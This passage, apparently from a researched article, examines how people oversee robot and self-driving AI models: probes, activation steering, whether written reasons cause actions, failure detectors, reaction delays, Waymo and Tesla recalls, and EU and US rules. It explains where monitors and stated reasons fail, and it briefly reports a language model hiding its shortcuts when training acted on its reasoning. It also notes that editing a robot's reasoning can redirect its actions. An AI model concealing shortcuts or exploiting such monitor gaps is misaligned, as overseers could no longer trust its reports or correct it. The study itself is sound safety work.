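| π0.5, all of LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 89.2% |

DROID contains 1,545 tasks, recorded on real robots in many places. The share of general features was about four times as high with DROID as with LIBERO, which suggests that varied demonstrations help networks form general features. The absolute shares are probably too low. A small statistical model classified features as general or memorised after training on 30 features that the researchers had labelled by hand for each dataset, and it relied partly on how many episodes a feature appeared in. It could therefore classify a feature for an uncommon object as memorised even if the feature worked wherever that object appeared, and Swann and colleagues mention mistakes of this kind.

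Some of the general features affected behaviour as expected from their descriptions. One became active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When the researchers kept this feature active in three simulated tasks, the robot hovered over the object and didn't pick it up. Another became active while the robot was carrying something. When they strengthened this feature, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Many other features with clear descriptions had little effect or an unpredictable one.

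It is still unclear whether much larger and more varied training solves the problem. Physical Intelligence reports new abilities in its 2026 model π0.7, but Grant and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether these come from recombining skills or from memorising more movements.

### Steering a robot with words it learned from text

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found evidence that concepts from a model's earlier training on text and pictures survive and can affect movement. They looked for neurons whose output corresponds to particular words in the model's vocabulary, such as "slow" or "up", and held groups of these neurons at a fixed value. In simulation, a gripper controlled by OpenVLA moved on average 28 per cent further when they did this to "fast" neurons than when they did it to "slow"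 ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned a version of π0 to control a real arm. In the demonstrations, people lifted a toy penguin to different heights and moved a toy seal at different speeds, but the instructions mentioned neither height nor speed. The model could therefore link "low" to a low path only through what it had learned about the word before fine-tuning. Steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering with the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the arm's usual behaviour was already high and fast. The speed test was less direct than the height test because the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done at each step.

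Buurmeijer and colleagues steered more specific choices. They trained a linear probe, with weights W and a constant b, to read a property of the robot's behaviour from its activations x. If the reading Wᵀx + b is below a chosen minimum m, they add the smallest change that raises it to m:

u = (m − Wᵀx − b) W / ‖W‖².

For example, if W is (3, 4), x is (1, 0) and b is 0, the reading is 3. If the minimum is 8, the method adds 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8) to x. The new activations are (1.6, 0.8), and their reading is 4.8 + 3.2 = 8. If the reading is already at or above the minimum, the method changes nothing.

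They tried this on π0.5, using a real arm for three choices and a simulation for the fourth:

| Preferred choice | Unsteered | With a reworded instruction | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| A glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 100% |
| Holding a full mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Holding a wine bottle by the base, not the top (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 73% |

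Each result on the real arm comes from 50 trials. These results pass the test that the injection experiments couldn't, because the action expert still worked out its own movements from the current images. They also show that a supervisor can sometimes influence a robot more reliably through its activations than through words. But the researchers trained each probe on 50 unsteered runs of the same task, so the "banana" direction might partly reflect how the robot begins to reach for the banana in that setting. The evidence for a concept would be stronger if the direction also made the robot choose bananas in another kitchen.

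Some information about the physical situation is easy to read. Buurmeijer and colleagues could predict the gripper's position well in all four models they tested, including OpenVLA, which receives only an image and an instruction and no measurement of where its arm is. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* that the model also has an internal model of how the world changes. They represented each situation as a list of numbers, subtracted each list from the next, and trained probes to predict the difference from OpenVLA's activations. The probes did better than a baseline that lacked those activations.

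The result may have a simpler explanation. What happens next depends largely on the robot's next movement, so a probe could predict much of the change by reading the planned movement. To show that OpenVLA uses a model of the world, researchers would need to alter its internal prediction of what will happen and see whether its movement changes, as they did with the internal representation of the board in Othello-GPT.

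### What an average leaves out

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that probes alone don't provide a common set of features for comparing different robot models, which is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders. Grant and colleagues found that simplifying the activations before training the autoencoders can discard information the robot needs. The robot model π0.5 has a separate set of activations for each of its 50 planned movements. Autoencoders trained on the average of these sets still accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the data. But when the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. With a separate reconstruction for each movement, it was 81.3 per cent.

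An example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose an activation is the sum of two parts. The first is +5 or −5, depending on the scene. The second is −1 when the gripper should stay open and +1 when it should close. The scene contributes a variance of 25 and the gripper a variance of 1. If half of the planned movements need an open gripper and half a closed one, averaging over them removes the second part, yet the average still accounts for 25/26, or 96 per cent, of the variation. The reconstruction looks excellent but lacks the information the robot needs to close its gripper at the right time.

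The damage depends on the model and on how researchers use the autoencoder. Averaging made almost no difference to SmolVLA, while X-VLA succeeded 80 per cent of the time with averaging and 51 per cent with separate reconstructions. In OpenVLA-OFT, success fell to 7 per cent when the averaged reconstruction replaced the activations, but was 73 per cent in a smaller test where researchers kept the original activations and only added their edit. A monitor that only reads averaged features wouldn't disturb the robot, but it could fail to distinguish a gripper approaching a cup from one about to close on it.

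## Can a robot's stated reasons be trusted?

Because activations are hard to read, some developers have the robot write its reasons in ordinary language. A driving model might write that it is slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping onto a crosswalk. A supervisor can read this statement without a probe or a sparse autoencoder, but it explains the car's behaviour only if the car is slowing down because of the pedestrian.

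Words describe a robot's movements only coarsely. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an arm's motion with 729 stock phrases, such as "move left". At each step the arm takes seven numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible commands. "Move left" covers a vast number of these, including some that would knock over a nearby cup. The robot's stated reasons may also come from a part of the system that has little influence on its motors.

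### Where the words come in

In some systems, the explanation has no influence on the movement. OmniDrive, a driving model, can answer questions about a scene, but the part that plans its path doesn't take that text as input (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). Even when its explanations are correct, they don't affect how it drives.

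Other systems write their reasoning first and feed it into the part that chooses the movement. Zawalski and colleagues call this *embodied chain-of-thought*. Before each movement, their version of OpenVLA restates the task, lists a plan, names the current step, describes the next motion and gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies the idea to driving. The model writes a sentence linking a manoeuvre to its cause, such as nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane, and a separate network then plans the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), that network also has access to the activations for the camera images, the prompt and the car's recent motion, so it could plan a path without using the sentence.

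A planner can also use words to command a separate motor network. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The planner checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides on a rain jacket, and tells the action model to pack it. Changing the planner's words changes the command, but the action model also receives camera images and may not follow the command. The action model can also write its own short thoughts, such as "move the gripper to the left". The DeepMind team thinks these thoughts make the robot safer and easier to interpret, but supports this with examples rather than a test of whether the thoughts cause the movements.

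The reasons in the training data are often guesses. The people who operated Zawalski and colleagues' robot had not recorded why they made each movement, so the researchers gave a language model the task, a description of the scene and the movements, and asked it to explain the movements. Song, Huai and colleagues did much the same for driving in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), where they showed GPT-4.1 the path that a human driver went on to take. Models trained this way learn to write explanations before they act by imitating ones that another model wrote when it already knew what had been done.

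### Better performance doesn't prove that the reasons matter

Written reasoning seems to help: it raised the success rate of Zawalski and colleagues' robot by 28 percentage points, in 314 real-world trials per method. It also lets people correct mistakes. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting this robot's reasoning in line with human feedback raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. In driving, *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a model that checks its planned manoeuvre before carrying it out, which improved the accuracy of its paths by up to 17.6 per cent and its results on safety measures by 20.5 per cent.

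But a robot can benefit from learning to write reasons without using the reasons it writes. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained a model on written reasoning but left the reasoning out of some examples so that the model could also act without writing. On 90 simulated tasks, it succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time without writing its reasoning, compared with 90.8 per cent for a model that always wrote it. Writing made more difference on a real arm with more varied tasks, where the robot was more likely to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle if it didn't write its reasoning.

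The safety gains in driving could also come from greater caution. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that reasoning about alternatives made driving models more cautious in general, while their explanations became more varied. A model that brakes more often may score better on safety even if its stated reasons are poor.

### Changing what a robot arm writes

Researchers can test a robot's written reason directly by changing it, leaving the scene alone, and seeing whether the movement changes to match. They can then change the scene and see whether the reason and the movement change together. Few groups have run either test on robots or vehicles, and the main experiments used simulations or recorded road scenes.

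Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated arm and writes a short paragraph before every ten movements. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 episodes of ten tasks:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
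| Correct | The robot's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct reasoning, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

If the robot followed only its reasoning, inserting the correct text should have restored its success rate to about 97 per cent. If it followed only the instruction, the rate should have stayed near 11.5 per cent. The actual rate was between the two, so the reasoning affects the movement but doesn't fully determine it. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the rate would be 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38 points below. They didn't test an empty paragraph, so some of the improvement may come from removing the wrong text rather than adding the right text.

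All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot needs words to identify the right one. In an earlier run, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered performance by 19 points on these tasks, but by only 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks, where language matters less. The effect also varies between models. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which another robot model, GraspVLA, received an instruction for one task and reasoning for a different one. It completed the task described in the reasoning 94 per cent of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

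A supervisor can correct some robots by editing their reasoning, but anyone else who gains access to that reasoning can also change what the robots do. Filters that check only the instruction given to the robot would miss such an edit.

### Changing what a car writes

The evidence from driving is less encouraging. Song and colleagues replaced their model's stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and its planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A version trained without reasoning scored 92.58, and one trained without reasoning or camera images scored 92.92. But a model that had images and reasoning scored only 54.56 when they removed the written details of the car's speed, recent path and route.

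They then mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model still gave correct reasons for the original direction but planned a path in the other one. The score covers only the next three seconds, when continuing as before is often nearly right, so in most scenes the model could score well with little use of its reasons. The reasons might matter more in an emergency, but a model that has learned to plan without them may still do so then.

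Manalu and colleagues measured how far the planned path moved instead of how good it was. For each edit they calculated

effect = (shift after changing the meaning) − (shift after a paraphrase),

where both shifts are average distances from the path the model planned with its own text. Subtracting the paraphrase removes the effect of merely rewording the sentence. As a yardstick, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For two of the four models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler had a larger average effect than changing its meaning.

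They also checked whether cars went the way they said they would. These are the results for three models on the same collection of real driving events:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision, as a share of blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% |

Of the systems compared, AutoVLA's stated reasons match its path most closely but influence it least. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the reasons and the path and so explain the match. A supervisor who only checked whether the two matched would trust AutoVLA's reasons more than the evidence justifies.

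Alpamayo-1.5 depends more on its words, and the 19 per cent may understate how much, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change, while nudging left instead of right should move the car only a metre or two. Rewriting the decision moved the end of its path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. But this measures only distance, so it doesn't show that the car followed the rewritten decision.

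The Alpamayo models' paths matched their stated direction no more often than chance. This may partly be because the researchers looked only at which side the path ended on. A car that stated "left" and nudged left around an obstacle on a right-hand bend would count as contradicting itself. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's typical endpoint differed by only one centimetre between "left" and "right", so the stated direction barely helped predict where the car would end up. This model had received extra training by trial and reward, which *Alpamayo-R1* reports improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37 per cent.

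### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also tested the same three models by editing the camera images to remove an object named in a model's reasoning, then running the model again. Across 425 removed objects, the new reasoning never treated a removed object as still there, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always change when the reasoning did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its stated plan changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

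Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, added hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 driving scenes. The reasoning given by the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 was an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9 per cent of cases, and its path was in 15.4 per cent. Both were appropriate, and the reasoning accounted for the path, in only 4.6 per cent. In one scene, the model wrote that it would yield to the cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

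The researchers also trained their own model, using a critic that rewarded agreement between the scene, the justification, the manoeuvre and the path. Its reasoning and path both responded to the hazard in 7.6 per cent of cases. They describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but the difference is between about five scenes and about three. The low rates may not carry over to real hazards, because Google's Gemini both added the hazards to the images and judged the responses, and none of the driving models had trained on AI-generated images.

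On about 20,000 ordinary scenes, the critic made a clearer difference. Gemini judged 61.4 per cent of the model's outputs consistent throughout, compared with 43.4 per cent for a version trained only to plan accurate paths. But Foutter and colleagues accept that a model could choose its path in some other way and then write an explanation that fits. Rewarding text for looking right also carries a risk. In the small training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, a language model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned when training acted on its written reasoning.

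### When the words are right and the movement is wrong

A robot's stated reasons can be accurate and still leave out the cause of a failure. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to write a plan before moving. On familiar tasks the plan was always correct, and most failures came from the movement. In one example, the arm planned to pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese. A supervisor who read the plan would know what the arm was supposed to do but not why it grasped the wrong item, and couldn't fix the problem by rewriting the plan.

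Wu and colleagues checked a robot arm's movements against its plan. Their system generates ten possible movements, simulates the result of each, and has a vision-language model pick one that achieves the plan. When they changed the background and camera angle, the arm succeeded 45 per cent of the time, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method. The check works even if the plan does not explain how the arm chooses its movements, but a real robot would need a reliable way to predict the result of each movement.

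Written reasons are therefore most useful for choices that people have words for, such as which object to pick up or whether to give way. They are much less useful for explaining why a gripper closed too early or a wheel turned too far, because the motor network computes these details without generating text about them. Designers could train it to describe them, but would have to test those descriptions in the same way. Recordings of the activations and movements might reveal more about such a failure, though the injection experiments on π0.5 show that researchers can easily misread those too.

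A robot's stated reasons can also go out of date as the scene changes. Zawalski and colleagues tried reusing parts of their robot's text for several steps, because it has to produce about 350 words and symbols for each movement, compared with 7 without reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measured how much a robot's action changes when researchers cut its reasoning short. The action generally depended less on the text when the robot wrote and moved at the same time, probably because the text lagged behind the scene. Writing everything afresh avoids the lag but is slow. Chen and colleagues' robot made about one movement a second this way, compared with three or four without writing. That may be fast enough for an arm on a table, but Uber's car in Tempe was travelling at 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres a second.

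## How can people supervise a machine while it moves?

*π0* (2024) describes a model that predicts 50 movements from each observation, and *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a later model that produces 50 joint and gripper commands per second. A robot arm that planned 50 movements at a time, made 50 per second, and finished each plan before using new images would move for a full second on old information. At half a metre per second, its gripper would travel 50 centimetres in that time. If a child reached into the workspace just after the cameras took a picture, the plan would not change until the second was over.

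Most people can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but taking over a machine takes longer because they first have to work out what is going wrong. The operator in the Tempe crash took nearly a second to start steering after she looked up. In driving simulators, people who have been doing something else typically need two seconds or more to take over.

A monitor that reads the policy's activations gets a new reading only when the policy computes a new plan. In the worst case, the monitor waits 1 second for new images and perhaps 0.05 seconds for the network to process them. The arm therefore keeps moving for more than 2 seconds if a person then needs 1 second to respond to the alarm, or for just over 1 second if the monitor stops the arm itself.

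*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out that a robot can make a new plan after carrying out only the first part of the current one, though this takes more computing. With 10 movements per plan, the wait for new images falls to 0.2 seconds. The monitor can then stop the arm after 0.25 seconds, but a person still needs about 1.25 seconds. Replanning more often therefore helps an automatic monitor far more than it helps a person.

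Delays in correction also matter more for machines that move. A supervisor can discard a language model's bad answer before anyone acts on it, but can't undo the damage after a robot breaks a glass. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), an executive at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, similarly says that nobody can hit "refresh" on a car.

The people at risk may not be supervising the machine. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour hit a nine-year-old girl who had stepped out between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car braked before hitting her, and her injuries were minor. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards.

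Training can't cover every situation a machine will meet. *SAFE* (2025) reports that vision-language-action models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but in only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones.

### Detectors that predict failure

*SAFE* introduced a failure detector meant to work on tasks it hasn't seen. It reads the last layer of the robot's network and learns from runs that people have marked only as successes or failures. In one version, a small network g scores the activations e at each step, a function σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector keeps a running total:

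sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

The detector raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold that changes during the run. Suppose the first four steps add 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the thresholds are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The totals are 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.9, so the alarm comes at the third step. The researchers set the thresholds from successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of successes would trigger an alarm. This guarantee holds only for new runs of the same kind, and it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

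When the researchers plotted one model's activations, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". Nobody had given the model a concept of failing. However, the detector may be responding to something that often accompanies failure, such as an arm that has stopped moving.

In simulation, this version's AUROC averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones, where the best earlier method scored 0.74. The score uses the highest total from the whole run, so an alarm after the cup hits the floor counts as much as one before. In two examples on a real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

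In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, only on activations recorded before the failure. They measure the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. A perfect detector would score 100, and random alarms would score about 20 or less.

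| Test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 75.5 | 34.9 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| GR00T, simulated | 74.1 | 51.2 | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| Simulated, with a whole skill left out of training | 62.5 | 30.1 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 44.5 | 25.1 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

The SAFE figures are for a second version, which has a memory instead of a running total. On unseen tasks with a real robot, both detectors did only slightly better than chance. The measure also scores an alarm a twentieth of a second before the failure the same as one three seconds before, though only the earlier alarm would help a person. *SAFE* and a successor, *FailureSpot* (2026), report when alarms come, but as a fraction of the run, so one twentieth means 1 second in a 20-second run and 3 seconds in a one-minute run.

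Other successors try to make detectors more robust. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE to conditions that change after training. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does. Together they did well on nearly all of six real-world tasks, while each alone did well on only some. But such a combination also produces both detectors' false alarms, unless designers make each one stricter.

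False alarms matter more as the robot improves. If it fails in a share π of runs, and the detector catches a share β of failures and wrongly flags a share α of successes, the probability that an alarm is real is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

An alarm with β = 0.6 and α = 0.2 sounds in 60 per cent of the runs where the robot fails and 20 per cent of those where it succeeds. If the robot fails half the time, 75 per cent of alarms are real. If it fails one time in ten, only 25 per cent are, so most of the alarms a person checks will be false. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking partly because it worried about false alarms.

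Podolinsky and colleagues choose a threshold that keeps both error rates within set limits. Their method reports when it can't find one, which is useful to know before a robot starts work. It found none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the limits. Where it did find a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on unseen tasks in 40 to 86 per cent of experiments, compared with at most 21 per cent for the earlier methods.

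People can use such a detector without understanding the policy's categories, but they have to recognise failures in order to label them. If a robot neatly shelved the supermarket's contaminated cheese and the labellers did not know about the contamination, they would record the run as a success in the training set.

### Limits on speed, distance and force

Designers can also limit what a robot does, whatever its network represents. Suppose an arm must stop before a person walking towards it can reach it. The person moves at speed p, the arm moves towards the person at speed r, the sensors and controller take t seconds to react, and the arm then takes b seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The safety system has to trigger at a distance of at least

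p(t + b) + rt + rb/2.

With p = 1.6 metres per second, r = 1, t = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres. If the arm moves twice as fast and brakes equally hard, b doubles and the distance rises to 1.92 metres. The calculation requires the arm's braking time, but not its concept of a cup or a person. It does rely on a minimal concept that designers supply, like that of Brooks's robot Allen, that anything that comes too close is a reason to stop.

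The limit also gets in the way of useful work. A robot can't hand someone a mug from 89 centimetres away, so designers have to let it come closer and restrict its speed and force instead. Speed and force limits reduce the harm from a collision, but they don't prevent mistakes a robot can make slowly and gently, such as putting a metal fork in a blender.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every path the driving software proposes, enforcing physical limits and traffic laws. The layer can check braking distance using only positions and speeds, but to check whether the car must stop for a school bus, it needs the category "school bus" and a way to tell whether the bus's signals are on. The layer also uses AI, so if it learned from the same data as the main system, it could make the same mistakes.

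### Asking a person for help

A driverless car can stop and request help from a person when its system is uncertain about a scene. The NTSB defines such remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere. It suits questions that can wait, because the person needs time to look at the scene and answer.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

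The agent gave the wrong answer, and the usual explanations for failed supervision don't fit this case. The car had already stopped, so nobody had to react within a second. It sent the agent the right question in ordinary words, so the agent didn't have to interpret an unfamiliar concept. Investigators haven't yet established why the agent got it wrong, but a second agent or an automatic check for flashing red lights might have caught the mistake.

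### Named objects or a single network

Designers can also make some of a driving system's categories visible. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network with three main parts. A fast part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar into a list of objects and their attributes. A slower vision-language model helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a clear lane. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. The parts also exchange learned activations that have no names, and training can adjust all three parts together.

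Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems as single networks that learn the whole driving task. Tesla previously used separate modules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modules were much easier to debug, but that putting human values into code was very difficult. *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, from Understanding AI, quotes him and argues that the companies exaggerate their differences. Waymo also trains its network end to end, and Wayve's own diagram includes a separate "safety expert" whose workings are unclear.

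With a list of named objects, an inspector can compare a recorded scene with what the system detected and see whether it missed a pedestrian or put one in the wrong place. The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash from a list of this kind. But Waymo's decoder also receives the unnamed activations, which could act like the side channel in a concept bottleneck model, so the path may depend on something else even if the list is correct. To test whether the path depends on a listed pedestrian, the inspector would have to remove the pedestrian from the list, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the path changes.

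With a single network, an inspector can replay scenes and judge the paths, or use probes, which have the weaknesses described earlier. The network can also produce a list of objects alongside its path, as Waymo's research model EMMA did. That list would be easy to check against the scene, but the path might not depend on it. Outsiders can't run most of these tests unless the company shares its software or data.

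### Recalls and investigations

Waymo's recalls show that a car can identify a hazard and still respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had updated their software on 17 November 2025, but according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Austin's school district reported five more incidents later that month. The remote agent's mistake came in January, after the recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another case on 25 March.

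A second recall covered up to 3,791 cars that could drive onto flooded roads. According to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. While working on a permanent fix, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from such roads, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA (2026). This measure works regardless of how the network represents water, but somebody first had to recognise flooding as a danger.

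Tesla's system, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras and on a driver who must be ready to take over. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

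The investigation suggests that outsiders can still find something to examine when a system is a single network. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's records in which the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. But Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting, which would leave some crashes unexamined.

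These cases don't show which design is safer, because the cars drive different distances in different conditions, and Tesla's have a driver. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. That is important evidence, and people can collect it without understanding the network's categories. But a car could illegally pass many school buses without affecting the figure, because the January incident and most others like it wouldn't count as serious-injury crashes.

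### What the law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They need to know what the system's categories cover to interpret its output correctly. They can stop it without knowing this if they notice the problem in time, which for a robot arm may mean within a second.

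The duty doesn't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Neither date will apply directly to most industrial robots, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that without this change, some manufacturers would have had to comply with two overlapping sets of rules. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the European Commission now has to write the AI Act's requirements into machinery law so that they apply from 2 August 2028. Motor vehicles were already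 in that part of the Act, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars either.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, has special rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. That is an awkward term for robots whose networks stop learning before they go on sale. Machines covered by these rules must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. An engineer can enforce a movement boundary without knowing anything about the network's concepts. But the machines must also, where relevant, tell operators what they are about to do and why, in a way the operators can understand. This requirement assumes that a machine's reasons can be put into words. The driving experiments show that a machine can give a clear reason that has little influence on its path.

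Rules for automated vehicles mostly apply to how the vehicles behave. Texas law requires a car to stop for a school bus that is displaying its signals, however the car's software classifies the bus. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, NHTSA can investigate suspected defects and demand information, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

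NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, shows what a regulator asks for when behaviour alone doesn't explain a failure. NHTSA asks how far away the system can classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and for pictures of its planned path with the relevant road users marked. These requests rely on the system having categories people can recognise, though NHTSA will accept comparable test data if Tesla has no such measurements. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility, how soon it alerts the driver, and what Tesla knows about drivers' reaction times. Tesla changed its warning of degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.
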